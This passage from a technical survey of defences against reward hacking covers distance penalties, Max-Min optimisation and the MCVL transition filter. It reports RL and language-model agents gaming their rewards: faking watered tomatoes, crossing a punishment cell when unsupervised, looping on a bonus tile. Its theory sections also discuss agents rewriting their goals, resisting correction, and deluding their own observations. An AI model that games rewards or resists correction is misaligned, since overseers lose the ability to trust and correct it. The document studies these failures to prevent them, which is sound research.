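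With the penalty, the agent's improvement over the reference policy varied a lot. In traffic and glucose, the best penalty closed about 85 per cent of the gap between the reference policy and the policy trained on the intended reward. In the pandemic simulator, it closed only about a fifth. The tomato robot did better with the penalty than with the intended reward, presumably because training on the intended reward didn't find the best policy. The language model has no figure in the last column because even the larger reward model could be hacked with enough optimisation.

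The table makes the method look better than it would in practice, because it uses the best weight for each penalty. The experimenters could find that weight only by looking at the intended reward, which designers normally don't have.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but treat the intended reward as only partly known. Their method, Max-Min, trains the agent to do as well as possible under whichever reward function is worst for it, among all those that have correlation $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy.

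The worst reward is low wherever the agent goes much more often than the reference policy, as far as the required correlation allows. Its effect can be written as a formula, so the program doesn't have to search for it. If $G$ is the gain in observed return, in standard deviations, the intended return gains at least

$$r\,G - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_0) - G^2}$$

of its own standard deviations. With $r = 0.8$, $G = 1.5$ and a divergence of 4, this comes to about 0.41, a little more than the 0.375 from Theorem 5.1. Some algebra shows that for any positive $G$ both bounds reach zero at the same divergence, here 6.25. They therefore certify the same policies as improvements on the reference, though they can disagree about which of two policies is better.

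The experiments used the same five kinds of environment. In the next table, the worst-case scores are scaled so that the reference policy gets 0. These scores leave out anything the reference policy never does, since the worst reward has no lower limit there.

| Environment | Intended reward: reference policy | Intended reward: ORPO | Intended reward: Max-Min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: Max-Min |
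|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

Max-Min has a better worst case than ORPO in all five environments, as expected, since it is trained to improve its worst case. Its worst-case scores are still all below 0, so it does not guarantee an improvement on the reference policy in any environment. On the intended reward used in the experiments, Max-Min beat the reference policy in all five environments and beat ORPO in two. ORPO scored below the reference policy in the pandemic simulator, where Laidlaw and colleagues had reported an improvement.

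ORPO's trouble came partly from its discriminator, which Liu and colleagues found had received too few updates to recognise behaviour that the reference policy never shows. When they trained the discriminator longer, ORPO's pandemic score rose to −11.06, but its scores in traffic and the tomato gridworld fell.

Designers who know more about the intended reward can narrow the set of possible rewards. A second version of the method, Linear Max-Min, assumes that the intended reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. Under that assumption, its worst-case score was 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic simulator. When the test used the features of the real intended reward, some of which the agent hadn't trained on, the scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

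Both versions need a value for $r$, and a poor choice can produce a policy worse than the reference policy. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. In traffic, Max-Min beat the reference policy at 0.3 and 0.4 and did worse than it at the other seven. They chose among the values by the worst-case score, which doesn't require the intended reward, and picked 0.3 in traffic. ORPO's results depended on how its weight was chosen. In the tomato gridworld, they trained it with the weights that its formula gives for the same nine correlations, and none of the resulting policies scored above 0.84, against 5.96 for the reference policy. The 9.10 in the table came from a weight chosen with the help of the intended reward.

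They also suggest estimating $r$ by getting the intended reward for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, which requires another trusted input, a judge who can score individual actions correctly. If 100 independent examples showed a correlation of 0.8, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.72 to 0.86. At the lower end, the guaranteed gain in the worked example of Theorem 5.1 drops from 0.375 to about 0.15.

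### Whether a suitable penalty weight exists

A penalty on distance from the safe policy has to be heavy enough to deter hacking and light enough to let the agent improve. Opryshko and colleagues tested whether any weight does both, for comparison with their own method, which screens new experience instead.

They used four gridworlds and ten seeds, meaning ten separate training runs with different random numbers. Each seed supplied three policies. The *frozen* policy learned in the Safe version of the gridworld and then stopped learning, the *hacking* policy learned from the observed reward, and the *intended* policy learned from the intended reward. The frozen policy served as the reference, and each policy got the score

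$$F(\pi) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\, D(\mu_\pi \| \mu_{\text{frozen}}),$$

where $D$ is either the KL divergence or the square root of the chi-squared divergence. A weight $\lambda > 0$ is suitable if the intended policy has the highest score of the three.

Write $J_F$, $J_H$ and $J_I$ for the observed returns of the frozen, hacking and intended policies, and $D_H$ and $D_I$ for the distances of the last two from the frozen policy. The frozen policy is at distance 0 from itself, so its score is just $J_F$. If $D_I > 0$, the intended policy beats it when

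$$\lambda < \frac{J_I - J_F}{D_I}.$$

The intended policy beats the hacking policy when $J_I - \lambda D_I > J_H - \lambda D_H$, which rearranges to $\lambda(D_H - D_I) > J_H - J_I$. What this requires depends on the distances:

- If $D_H > D_I$, the weight must satisfy $\lambda > (J_H - J_I)/(D_H - D_I)$.
- If $D_H = D_I$, no weight makes a difference, and the intended policy needs the higher observed return.
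- If $D_H < D_I$, the weight must satisfy $\lambda < (J_I - J_H)/(D_I - D_H)$. When the hack has the higher observed return, as it normally does, the right-hand side is negative and no positive weight will do.

So a suitable weight normally exists only if the hack is much further from the frozen policy than the intended behaviour. In the rough calculation for Box Moving, the hack had an observed return of about 41 and the intended strategy about 10. Suppose the frozen policy earns 6 and the intended policy is at distance 1 from it. The weight must then be below 4 and above $31/(D_H - 1)$, which is possible only if the hack is more than 8.75 times as far from the frozen policy as the intended policy is.

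Opryshko and colleagues turned each learned set of values into a policy in two ways. *Softmax* gives every action some probability and favours actions with higher values, while *ε-greedy* takes the highest-valued action but has a 5 per cent chance of choosing at random instead. The table shows how many of the ten seeds had a suitable weight.

| Policies and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
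|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax, KL | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| ε-greedy, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| ε-greedy, KL | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

In Rocks and Diamonds, where a switch makes worthless rocks give more reward than diamonds, no weight worked in any seed. Even where a weight did work for several seeds, it may have differed from seed to seed.

The test only scores three ready-made policies and doesn't train any with the penalty. Training could find a different policy, such as one that improves on the frozen policy without reaching the intended one. This may be why the results for tomato watering differ so much from those of Laidlaw and colleagues, whose penalised robot clearly outdid its reference policy, though the two experiments also used different reference policies. The test does show that a distance penalty can fail at every weight to pick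 out the intended policy, even when the reference policy is perfectly safe.

### Where the reference policy comes from

In the traffic simulator, the reference policy was based on a common model of human driving. Opryshko and colleagues trained theirs in a safe environment, so their trusted policy depended on a trusted environment. Other designers use recordings of people doing the task. For language models, the reference is usually an earlier version of the model, which isn't obviously free of hacks.

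Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested this on the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small environments from 2017 that record both an observed reward and a hidden score based on what the designers intended. They converted the grids to text and gave them to four language models without training them on the tasks. In Absent Supervisor, the shortest route to the goal crosses a cell where the agent loses observed reward only if a supervisor is present, but loses points on the hidden score either way. All four models took the short route whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the observed reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. In Tomato Watering, where the agent can make the tomatoes look watered, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the observed reward and 3.4 on the hidden score. Three of the four models had such a gap in Tomato Watering,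 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct had none.

These gaps don't prove that the models were pursuing the reward. The prompt described neither the goal nor the rewards, so a model that crossed the punishment cell may just have been heading for the goal. In another gridworld, Boat Race, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached 48 without that instruction. The motive hardly matters to a designer looking for a reference policy, though, because a penalty on distance from that policy would preserve the short route in either case.

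A good hidden score can also mislead. In a gridworld that tests whether agents avoid being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41, close to the maximum. Its written reasoning showed that it walked onto the interruption tile because it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, from the Qwen2.5 family, on the observed reward, with a KL penalty weighted at 0.01. Before training, these models did badly on both scores, with no comparable gap between them. In Boat Race, the two largest models learned to step on and off a single arrow tile instead of completing laps. They ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. Completing laps would have earned about 50. A heavier penalty might have prevented the loop, but only by keeping the models close to a policy that couldn't do the task. The hidden score had improved from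 between −23 and −29 before training, so the trained models hadn't hacked the reward by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. This shows how low a standard that definition sets when the reference policy is poor.

If the reference policy already hacks often, the penalties stop working as intended. Suppose it takes a shortcut in 20 per cent of its runs. A quantiliser that keeps the top fifth may then take the shortcut every time. An agent that always takes it, and otherwise behaves like the reference, has a KL divergence over whole runs of $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$, compared with $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ if the reference took it once in 1,000 runs. The chi-squared divergence is 4 instead of 999. An agent that keeps hacking in 20 per cent of its runs incurs no penalty, and a heavier weight doesn't help, since it pulls the agent back towards the same 20 per cent. Designers need to check how often the reference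 policy hacks on the task before they rely on a penalty, which requires some other way to recognise a hack.

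## Judging new experience by values learned before any hacking

An agent that has learned sensible values before it encounters a hack can use them to judge what it learns afterwards. A person may, for example, refuse an addictive drug because they care about their family and expect the drug to make them care less, even if they would be content once addicted. Researchers who study artificial agents call this *current utility optimisation*, because the agent uses its current *utility function*, which scores outcomes, to judge any change to its values. As a defence against reward hacking, it relies on the agent's early experience instead of a reference policy.

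### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

The idea comes from theoretical work on agents that can alter their own code. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, describes how Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring let such an agent choose its next program by estimating each candidate's future value. Hibbard then proved that an agent that changes its program only for a strict improvement never changes its utility function. Its current program already picks the best available actions, as judged by its current utility function, so no replacement can score higher. The proof assumes that the environment can't read or overwrite the program.

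*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows which agents this argument applies to. In its example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on legal moves and wins. A bug lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it submits the command depends on how it calculates the command's value. Suppose that, measured by the original function, good play earns 0.6 per step, while an agent with the new function would earn 0.1 because it has no reason to play well.

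| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects its later moves to follow | Value per step if it keeps its goal | Value per step if it rewrites its goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The function it will have then | Its present plan | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | Its present function | Its present plan | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | Its present function | Whatever goal it has by then | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal. The ignorant agent calculates the same value whether or not it rewrites its goal, so it may do so by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to leave its goal alone. Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved that every optimal policy of a realistic agent makes only harmless changes, whereas Hibbard had shown only that a harmless optimal policy exists.

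A realistic agent would protect a bad utility function as firmly as a good one, so it would resist designers who tried to correct a mistake. The theorem also covers only changes to the agent itself, so the agent might still tamper with the chess program to receive high rewards without winning.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a design that accepts correction. In their version of Rocks and Diamonds, the agent's reward function wrongly rewards rocks at first, and visiting the user corrects it to reward diamonds. The agent can also change the function by stepping on special tiles. An ordinary agent makes the function reward both and collects both. An agent that judges plans by its current function, and foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and collects rocks. If the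 agent instead plans as though its current function will stay in force, it has no reason to avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds.

The last of these agents closely resembles the ignorant chess player. Its indifference makes it vulnerable to accidents but also lets designers correct it, so they have to decide whether preventing accidents or allowing correction matters more. The results also assume that nothing in the environment reacts to the reward function. Otherwise, an agent might change its goal to convince others that it will cooperate.

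### Treating each new transition as a change of values

Opryshko and colleagues turned the idea into a working method, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL). In the 2016 theory, ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification, because a learning agent still follows one fixed rule for turning its history into actions. MCVL counts learning from new experience as self-modification, because a transition in the replay buffer can change the agent's value estimates and then its policy. Before adding a transition, the agent checks whether the change would be good by its current estimates.

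The method works as a filter around an ordinary value-based learner:

1. **Learn from seed data.** The agent first trains on transitions that are free of hacks. It fits a reward model $R_\psi(s,a)$ to the observed rewards and learns a value function $Q_\theta(s,a)$ in the usual way.
2. **Look for surprises.** For each new transition, the agent compares the observed reward with the reward model's prediction. If they differ by less than a threshold, the transition goes straight into the buffer. The threshold in the gridworlds was 0.05, with rewards scaled to lie between −1 and 1.
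3. **Forecast.** If the reward is surprising, the agent makes two copies of its networks and trains both for the same number of updates. One copy trains on the existing buffer, while the other also gets the new transition in every batch. Box Moving used 500 updates and the other gridworlds 5,000 or 7,500.
4. **Score.** The agent runs both resulting policies from the same starting states and scores them with its current return estimator. In most gridworlds, it ran each policy 20 times for 30 steps.
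5. **Accept or reject.** If the policy trained with the new transition scores at least as high as the other, the transition enters the buffer. Otherwise the agent discards it and restarts the environment.

The return estimator scores a trajectory $\tau$ of $n$ steps as

$$\hat G_n(\tau) = R_\psi(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R_\psi(s_1,a_1) + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} R_\psi(s_{n-1},a_{n-1}) + \gamma^n Q_\theta(s_n,a_n).$$

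The first $n$ terms are the discounted predicted rewards, and the last term estimates the rewards after that. A policy's score, $\hat J(\pi)$, is the average over its runs. The observed reward of the new transition isn't in the formula, so it affects the comparison only through the behaviour that one copy learns from it.

The estimator stays frozen only while the agent compares the two policies. Between comparisons, it keeps learning from the buffer, so the agent can come to value new sources of reward. This can also let through hacks that grow gradually. A hack triggers no check if its reward exceeds the predicted reward by less than the threshold. Once the reward model has learned to predict that reward, a hack with a slightly higher reward can get through.

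Like the realistic agent, MCVL scores the future with its present values and anticipates how learning will change its behaviour. It also has the same weakness. If the seed data teach it the wrong values, it will tend to reject the experience that could correct them.

### Two surprising rewards in Box Moving

In Box Moving, the filter treats two bonuses of the same size differently. As in the earlier calculation, a round of two steps earns +1 on the up-arrows and −1 at the bottom tile, not counting the +5. Suppose the agent has learned these ordinary rewards accurately in the Safe version.

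In the Full version, the agent presses the bottom tile while exploring and receives the +5. Its reward model had not predicted this reward, so the agent makes its two forecasts. The copy without the new transition keeps stepping between the up-arrows. In 30 steps it completes 15 rounds, which are worth about 8.1 after discounting, and the value function adds about 2.2 for later steps.

The copy trained with the new transition learns to keep pressing the tile. The frozen reward model scores only the sinking box, not the +5, so the same 15 rounds are worth −8.1. The value function still adds up to 2.2, because it was learned in Safe and its estimates are based on the agent returning to the up-arrows after step 30.

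The +5 on the top cell in No-Hack is just as surprising and triggers the same check. The copy that learns to collect this bonus also keeps moving the box up. The frozen reward model fully rewards moving the box but doesn't reward the bonus, so this copy scores the same as one trained without the transition.

| Forecast policy | Predicted rewards, 30 steps | Value function's part | Score | Decision |
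|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the new transition | 8.1 | 2.2 | 10.3 | – |
| With the +5 at the bottom (Full) | −8.1 | at most 2.2 | at most −5.9 | Reject |
| With the +5 at the top (No-Hack) | 8.1 | 2.2 | 10.3 | Accept |

The hack in Full would have won by about 41 to 10 if scored by the observed reward. Accepting ties matters in No-Hack because a frozen estimator can't credit a new kind of reward in advance. In experiments, Opryshko and colleagues found that MCVL rejected the harmful transitions in Full and admitted every transition in No-Hack, where it learned the best policy.

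### The guarantee and what it takes for granted

The filter comes with a guarantee that depends on the accuracy of the estimator. Let $\tilde\pi^+$ be the policy trained with the new transition and $\tilde\pi^0$ the one trained without it. Suppose that for both policies the score is within $\varepsilon$ of the intended return:

$$|\hat J(\pi) - J_{R^*}(\pi)| \le \varepsilon.$$

If the new transition would lower the intended return by more than $2\varepsilon$, the filter rejects it. The proof takes one line:

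$$\hat J(\tilde\pi^+) \le J_{R^*}(\tilde\pi^+) + \varepsilon < J_{R^*}(\tilde\pi^0) - \varepsilon \le \hat J(\tilde\pi^0).$$

The outer inequalities follow from the estimator's accuracy, and the middle one follows from the assumed loss of more than $2\varepsilon$. So any transition the filter accepts lowers the intended return by at most $2\varepsilon$. The same argument with the two policies swapped shows that the filter never rejects a transition that would raise the intended return by more than $2\varepsilon$.

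Each of these statements concerns a single decision. They do not limit the total loss of an agent that accepts many transitions and loses a little less than $2\varepsilon$ on each.

Opryshko and colleagues also derive how large $\varepsilon$ can be. Let $\varepsilon_R$ be the reward model's largest error about the intended reward and $\varepsilon_Q$ the value function's largest error about the intended return. If the agent scores its policies with the environment's true dynamics and enough runs to average out chance, then

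$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R + \gamma^n \varepsilon_Q.$$

At $\gamma = 0.95$ and $n = 30$, the reward error is multiplied by about 15.7 and the value error by about 0.21. With a reward error of 0.05 and a value error of 1, the bound is $0.79 + 0.21 = 1$, so the filter is guaranteed to reject a transition only if it would lower the intended return by more than about 2.

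Longer runs don't improve the bound for these errors, because an error of 0.05 on every future reward also adds up to 1. They help when the value function is less reliable. With a value error of 3, the bound falls from about 2.2 for runs of 10 steps to 1.4 for runs of 30. In early experiments with much shorter runs, the filter sometimes favoured a hacking policy that stayed in one place, because the honest policy had to cross several low-reward states before reaching a better region.

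The value error may be larger than 1 for a policy that hacks. In the Box Moving example, the value function gave the future a value of about +10.3, when the hacking policy's real future was worth −10.3. That error of about 20 raised the policy's score by up to 4.4 points, from −10.3 to −5.9. The guarantee still applies because the hack loses about 20 points, more than twice 4.4, but it wouldn't apply to a hack that lost less than 8.8 points with the same error. Opryshko and colleagues expect errors to cancel in practice because the same estimator scores both policies from the same starting states. This should work best when the two policies visit similar states, but a hack often takes the agent to new ones.

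The guarantee also assumes most of what a defence is supposed to provide. Both errors measure distance from the *intended* reward, which the agent never observes. If the reward model had learned to predict +5 at the bottom tile in Box Moving, its error would be 5 and the bound on $\varepsilon$ would rise to nearly 80, far larger than any return at stake. An estimator that accurately predicts the intended return of any policy the agent might learn is itself a trusted reward, learned from data instead of given by the designers. Its accuracy has to come from the seed data, and in the experiments a filter without seed data did no better than the ordinary learner.

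### Results on seven tasks

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four gridworlds and on three tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They built the filter around DDQN for the gridworlds and, for MuJoCo, around TD3, which handles continuous actions such as joint torques.

| Task | Intended behaviour | Hack |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move the box up | Press the +5 tile at the bottom |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach the goal without crossing the punishment cell | Cross it when the supervisor is away, which is half of the time |
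| Tomato Watering | Keep the tomatoes watered | Step into a bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Bring diamonds to the goal area and keep rocks out | Flip a switch that changes the reward for rocks from −1 to +10 |
| Reacher | Move the tip of a robot arm to a target | Hold the tip in a small hidden region for 15 steps to get +50 |
| Ant | Walk forward on four legs | Hit the ground hard at speed, which adds ten times the contact force to the reward |
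| HalfCheetah | Run forward | Keep the front tip low at speed, which adds a point per millimetre |

The experiments used ten random seeds per task and compared MCVL with the ordinary learner, an Oracle trained on the intended reward, and a policy that stopped learning after the seed data. The ordinary learners hacked the reward. MCVL's final performance was comparable to the Oracle's in all seven tasks, although its average was slightly lower in HalfCheetah. The policy that stopped learning did much worse than the Oracle in the three MuJoCo tasks, so MCVL did more than preserve what the agent had already learned.

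MCVL even reached good performance sooner than the Oracle in Box Moving, Absent Supervisor and Tomato Watering. Opryshko and colleagues suspect that rejecting transitions that would sharply change behaviour gives the agent something like a curriculum early in training, but they didn't test this.

The results are encouraging, but the experimenters built or adapted the tasks to have distinct hacks that the seed data didn't contain. The filter could fail if the reward model had already learned to assign the hack a high value, as it might in the boat race, where ordinary play also earns points for hitting targets.

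The checks require a lot of computation. In Ant and HalfCheetah, each check takes 20,000 training updates and 200,000 simulation steps, in a training run of only a million steps. The method is practical only if checks are rare or much faster than ordinary training. On average, training with the filter took 1.8 times as long as ordinary training in Reacher (135 minutes against 75), 3.0 times as long in Ant and 4.2 times as long in HalfCheetah. The slowdown depended mainly on how often a surprising reward triggered a check.

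Keeping checks rare requires a high threshold. In Ant and HalfCheetah the threshold was 2 points per step, so a hack could add almost 2,000 points over a 1,000-step episode without triggering a check.

### Why the agent forecasts and then discards

The forecasts take the most computation of any part of the method, so Opryshko and colleagues tried to do without them. One variant used the agent's current values to compare its policy before and after a single training update. It didn't reliably prevent hacking in Box Moving, because one update hardly changes what the agent does. The policy changes only once the value function starts to score the hack higher, and by then the reward model has learned from the same transitions and scores it higher too.

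Forecasts that are too short cause a milder version of the same problem. They let some harmful transitions through, so the agent still learns the hack, but more slowly.

The second forecast, without the new transition, is also necessary. At first the experimenters trained only one copy, with the new transition, and compared it with the agent's current policy. The copy sometimes scored higher because it had trained for longer and become better at the honest task. Training both copies equally removes this advantage.

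Another variant reduced computation by skipping the forecasts and discarding every transition with a surprising reward. This removed useful experience along with the hacks, and the agent never reached the best performance. Checking every transition worked about as well as checking only the surprising ones but took more computation.

In the *Punishment* variant, the agent kept each rejected transition but replaced its reward with a large negative number. This was less effective than discarding the transition. As punished transitions accumulated in the buffer, they trained the copies to avoid the hack during forecasting. When the agent encountered the hack again, the copy trained with the new transition no longer learned to exploit it, so the two forecasts were similar and the hack was harder for the filter to detect.

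Restarting the environment after a rejection solves a related problem. If the agent carries on from the middle of a hack, the next suspicious transition begins in a state that nothing in the buffer connects to the initial state. The copy then can't learn how to get there, so its forecast shows no hack. In Rocks and Diamonds, the experimenters also had to score policies from the initial state. The agent couldn't remove a rock once it had pushed it into the goal area, so both forecasts had the rock there whatever the agent had learned.

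### Training on a frozen reward model instead

If the reward model is accurate enough to judge policies, the agent could train directly on its predicted rewards. Opryshko and colleagues tested this with a baseline called Freeze RM. They trained the reward model on the seed data and froze it, then let the agent continue learning in the full environment from predicted rather than observed rewards. The agent admitted every transition and ran no forecasts.

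Freeze RM matched the Oracle in five of the seven tasks: Box Moving, Rocks and Diamonds, Reacher, Ant and HalfCheetah. In these tasks, most of the protection evidently came from the seed data and from ignoring later rewards, and the forecasts added little to average performance.

Freeze RM failed badly in Absent Supervisor, where nine of its ten runs ended below the worst Oracle run, while MCVL stayed level with the Oracle. The seed data came from a version in which the supervisor was always present, so the frozen model had to extrapolate rewards to scenes without one. The agent's observed return was also low, which suggests that it was following the model's errors rather than exploiting the loophole in the observed reward. Freeze RM also hacked in Tomato Watering, but the comparison is unfair because MCVL used a special transition model that Freeze RM could not use.

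That leaves Absent Supervisor as the only task in which screening clearly improved average performance in a fair comparison. Ant and HalfCheetah gave weaker evidence in favour of screening. In one Ant seed, the agent exploited errors in the frozen reward model until its predicted return was far above anything achievable, while its true performance collapsed. Three Freeze RM seeds in Ant and three in HalfCheetah ended below the worst Oracle seed, compared with two MCVL seeds in Ant and one in HalfCheetah.

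The Ant seed shows that an agent trained directly on a learned reward may search for behaviour the reward model overrates. In MCVL, the reward model only accepts or rejects changes that the agent proposes for other reasons, so the agent has less opportunity to find the model's errors. MCVL can also learn about rewards that were missing from the seed data, which a frozen model can't do. Both advantages should matter more in complicated tasks, where a small seed dataset can't cover everything. Opryshko and colleagues expect this too, but their seven tasks provide little evidence for it so far. Designers with good seed data would do well to try the frozen model first, since it needs no forecasts.

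### A transition model that the hack can't deceive

Tomato Watering was the only task where MCVL needed further help, because the bucket distorts the return estimates as well as the agent's observations. The reward model predicts rewards from the scene as the agent sees it. In the Safe version, which has no bucket, it learned that scenes full of watered tomatoes bring high rewards. If the agent scores its forecast policies by running them in the full environment, the policy that goes to the bucket makes the tomatoes look watered, so the estimator rates it highly.

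Ring and Orseau (2011) had described this problem in general terms in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagined a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent change its own observations. They considered four kinds of agent and concluded that the box would undermine all but the knowledge-seeking one. Current utility optimisation doesn't help when the utility function takes observations as its input, because the agent can leave the function intact and feed it false observations.

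Hibbard proposed calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. In one example, the agent earns 1 each time it correctly predicts an observable variable that may change every fourth step. It can also overwrite its observations. If it leaves them unaltered, it is right on three steps out of four and on half of the remaining ones, which averages 0.875. If it overwrites them, it can only guess, and it averages 0.5. The agent therefore has a reason not to overwrite its observations. Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the more general point that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the underlying state.

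Opryshko and colleagues used the same remedy. For scoring, they gave the agent a transition model that tracks the real condition of each tomato, whatever the agent sees from the bucket. They compare this to a person in virtual reality who still knows where their body is. When the model simulates a policy that stays at the bucket, the tomatoes dry out, and the estimator gives the policy a low score. MCVL prevented the hack only when it used this model.

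The transition model is thus another trusted input. In the other main experiments, the environment itself served as the transition model, so the agent tried out suspected hacks to see where they led. That is harmless in a simulation but could be dangerous with a real robot. In Box Moving, a small neural network trained as the transition model on 50 episodes of random exploration worked as well as the environment itself. The model only has to be accurate enough for honest behaviour to rank above hacking.

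A learned model would be harder to trust in Tomato Watering. A network trained to predict the agent's next observation may learn that the bucket fills the scene with watered tomatoes, which correctly predicts what the agent will see. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest a possible solution for temporary deceptions, which is to train the model to predict later observations as well, since this encourages it to retain the real state. In the gridworld, it would have to remember which tomatoes were dry in order to predict the view from outside the bucket. Designers would then need a reward function that interprets this memory correctly, because an agent could also exploit a misreading.

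Examples alone may not be enough to teach such a reward function. The Alignment Forum post *Stable Pointers to Value II* considers a system that learns from labelled examples what counts as building a bridge. It could learn that a bridge is whatever people labelled as one in its training data. This wrong rule fits the data at least as well as the right one, and more labelled examples can't rule it out, because it will fit those too. The designers of Tomato Watering didn't have this problem, because they wrote the gridworld and could look up which tomatoes were dry.

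## Where data free of hacks comes from

Values learned before any hacking are only as good as the data they come from. To get seed data for the gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues built a safe version of each environment by removing the hack. For the three robot tasks, they let the agent act at random in the full environment and assumed it would not trigger the hack by accident.

| Task | Source of the seed data | Steps | What keeps the hack out |
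|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Safe version | 1,000 | There is no +5 tile |
| Absent Supervisor | Safe version | 10,000 | The supervisor is always present |
| Tomato Watering | Safe version | 10,000 | There is no bucket |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Safe version | 15,000 | There is no switch |
| Reacher | Random actions | 30,000 | The arm must stay in a small region for 15 steps |
| Ant | Random actions | 100,000 | The robot must hit the ground hard while moving fast |
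| HalfCheetah | Random actions | 100,000 | The robot must keep its front low while moving fast |

### Taking the hack out

The safe versions keep the observations, actions and ordinary rewards of the full environment and remove only the hack. Designers can do this only if they know the hack, and then they can often remove it from the full environment too. For example, a designer who can delete the +5 tile from Box Moving could train an ordinary learner in the corridor without it.

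A safe version is more useful when designers can rule out a hack in the laboratory but not in use. In the safe version of Absent Supervisor, for example, the supervisor is always there, so crossing the punishment cell always lowers the observed reward. A company can likewise have someone watch every run of a prototype, but could never watch every machine it sells. Its engineers don't have to foresee what an unwatched machine might do, as long as they know the reward is accurate while someone is watching.

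A hack that nobody has thought of stays in the safe version. If the agent finds it there, the reward model learns to predict the extra reward, and later checks don't flag the hack. The gridworld experiments can't show how often this would happen, because the experimenters knew the hack in each one.

### Leaving the hack to chance

Designers don't need to know the hack if they collect data from an agent that acts at random, but random actions must rarely trigger it. This method would have failed in the gridworlds, where such an agent soon runs into the hack.

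In Reacher, the hack requires the tip of the arm to stay in the region for 15 consecutive steps of a 50-step episode, while random torques push it around. Suppose the tip enters the region once per episode and has a 50 per cent chance of staying there at each later step. It then completes the 15 steps about once in 16,000 episodes, so the 600 episodes of seed data have about a 4 per cent chance of containing the hack. If the chance of staying is 70 per cent, they will contain about four hacks on average. The 50 and 70 per cent figures are invented, but they show how a somewhat larger region or a more sluggish arm could put hacks in the seed data.

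The ordinary learner typically finds this hack when an episode's target happens to lie inside the region. An agent that has learned to hold the tip on the target keeps it in the region long enough to get the bonus, just by doing its task well.

The hacks in Ant and HalfCheetah also take skill. The bonus in Ant requires a total contact force above 400 while the robot moves forward faster than 3.5, and the one in HalfCheetah requires the front tip to be below −0.23 at a speed above 6 (all in the simulator's units). A robot that moves its joints at random might meet the force or tip condition, but it will rarely move fast enough to earn the bonus.

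Random data are therefore a reasonable choice when only a competent agent can carry out the hack, but a poor one when an agent can do it by accident, as with the house robot that might wander into the shower. Designers who don't know the hack can't be sure which case applies. Opryshko and colleagues knew because they had set the thresholds themselves.

Random data also show mostly incompetent behaviour, so the agent has to judge running by values it learned from stumbling.

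### How much seed data Box Moving needed

Opryshko and colleagues varied how long agents trained in the safe version of Box Moving. MCVL gave no protection without this training, but it avoided the hack in some seeds after 100 steps and in all seeds after 300. Most agents hadn't found the best policy for the safe version by then.

An agent can reject a hack before it has mastered the task because the filter only compares two forecasts. The forecasts must rank a sinking box below a rising one, but they can be quite wrong about how much worse it is. In the worked example for Box Moving, the honest forecast was at least 16 points higher, so a rough estimate would often have ranked the two correctly.

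Box Moving is an easy case, though. The agent has only two moves and a short corridor, so 300 steps cover most of what can happen. The experimenters didn't run the same test in the other environments, where they used at least ten times as much seed data as in Box Moving.

### When the full environment looks different

Networks trained on clean data can still learn values that are wrong outside that data. Opryshko and colleagues increased the number of supervisors in the Absent Supervisor environment from one to ten. The change was purely visual, yet MCVL became less consistent at detecting transitions that led to hacking, and the networks' predicted rewards were far from the true ones.

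The networks' input format suggests a reason. Each input is a list of ones and zeros that records which objects are in which cells. Supervisors are always present in the safe version, so the seed data can't show whether they affect the reward, and a network may happen to give them some weight. When they are absent in the full version, that weight shifts the prediction. With ten supervisors, many more entries change at once, so the shift is probably larger.

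In another test, the experimenters removed two walls after the agent had trained in the safe version. This opened a new route around the punishment cell that was shorter than the old detour but still slower than crossing the cell. The agent learned the new route, so the filter didn't prevent it from improving, but the filter rejected hacks less reliably than before.

In both tests, the agent had to generalise from the safe environment to a full environment that differed in more than the hack. MCVL's guarantee requires the reward model to be accurate even in states that never occur in the safe environment, so more data from that environment can't verify the model's accuracy there.

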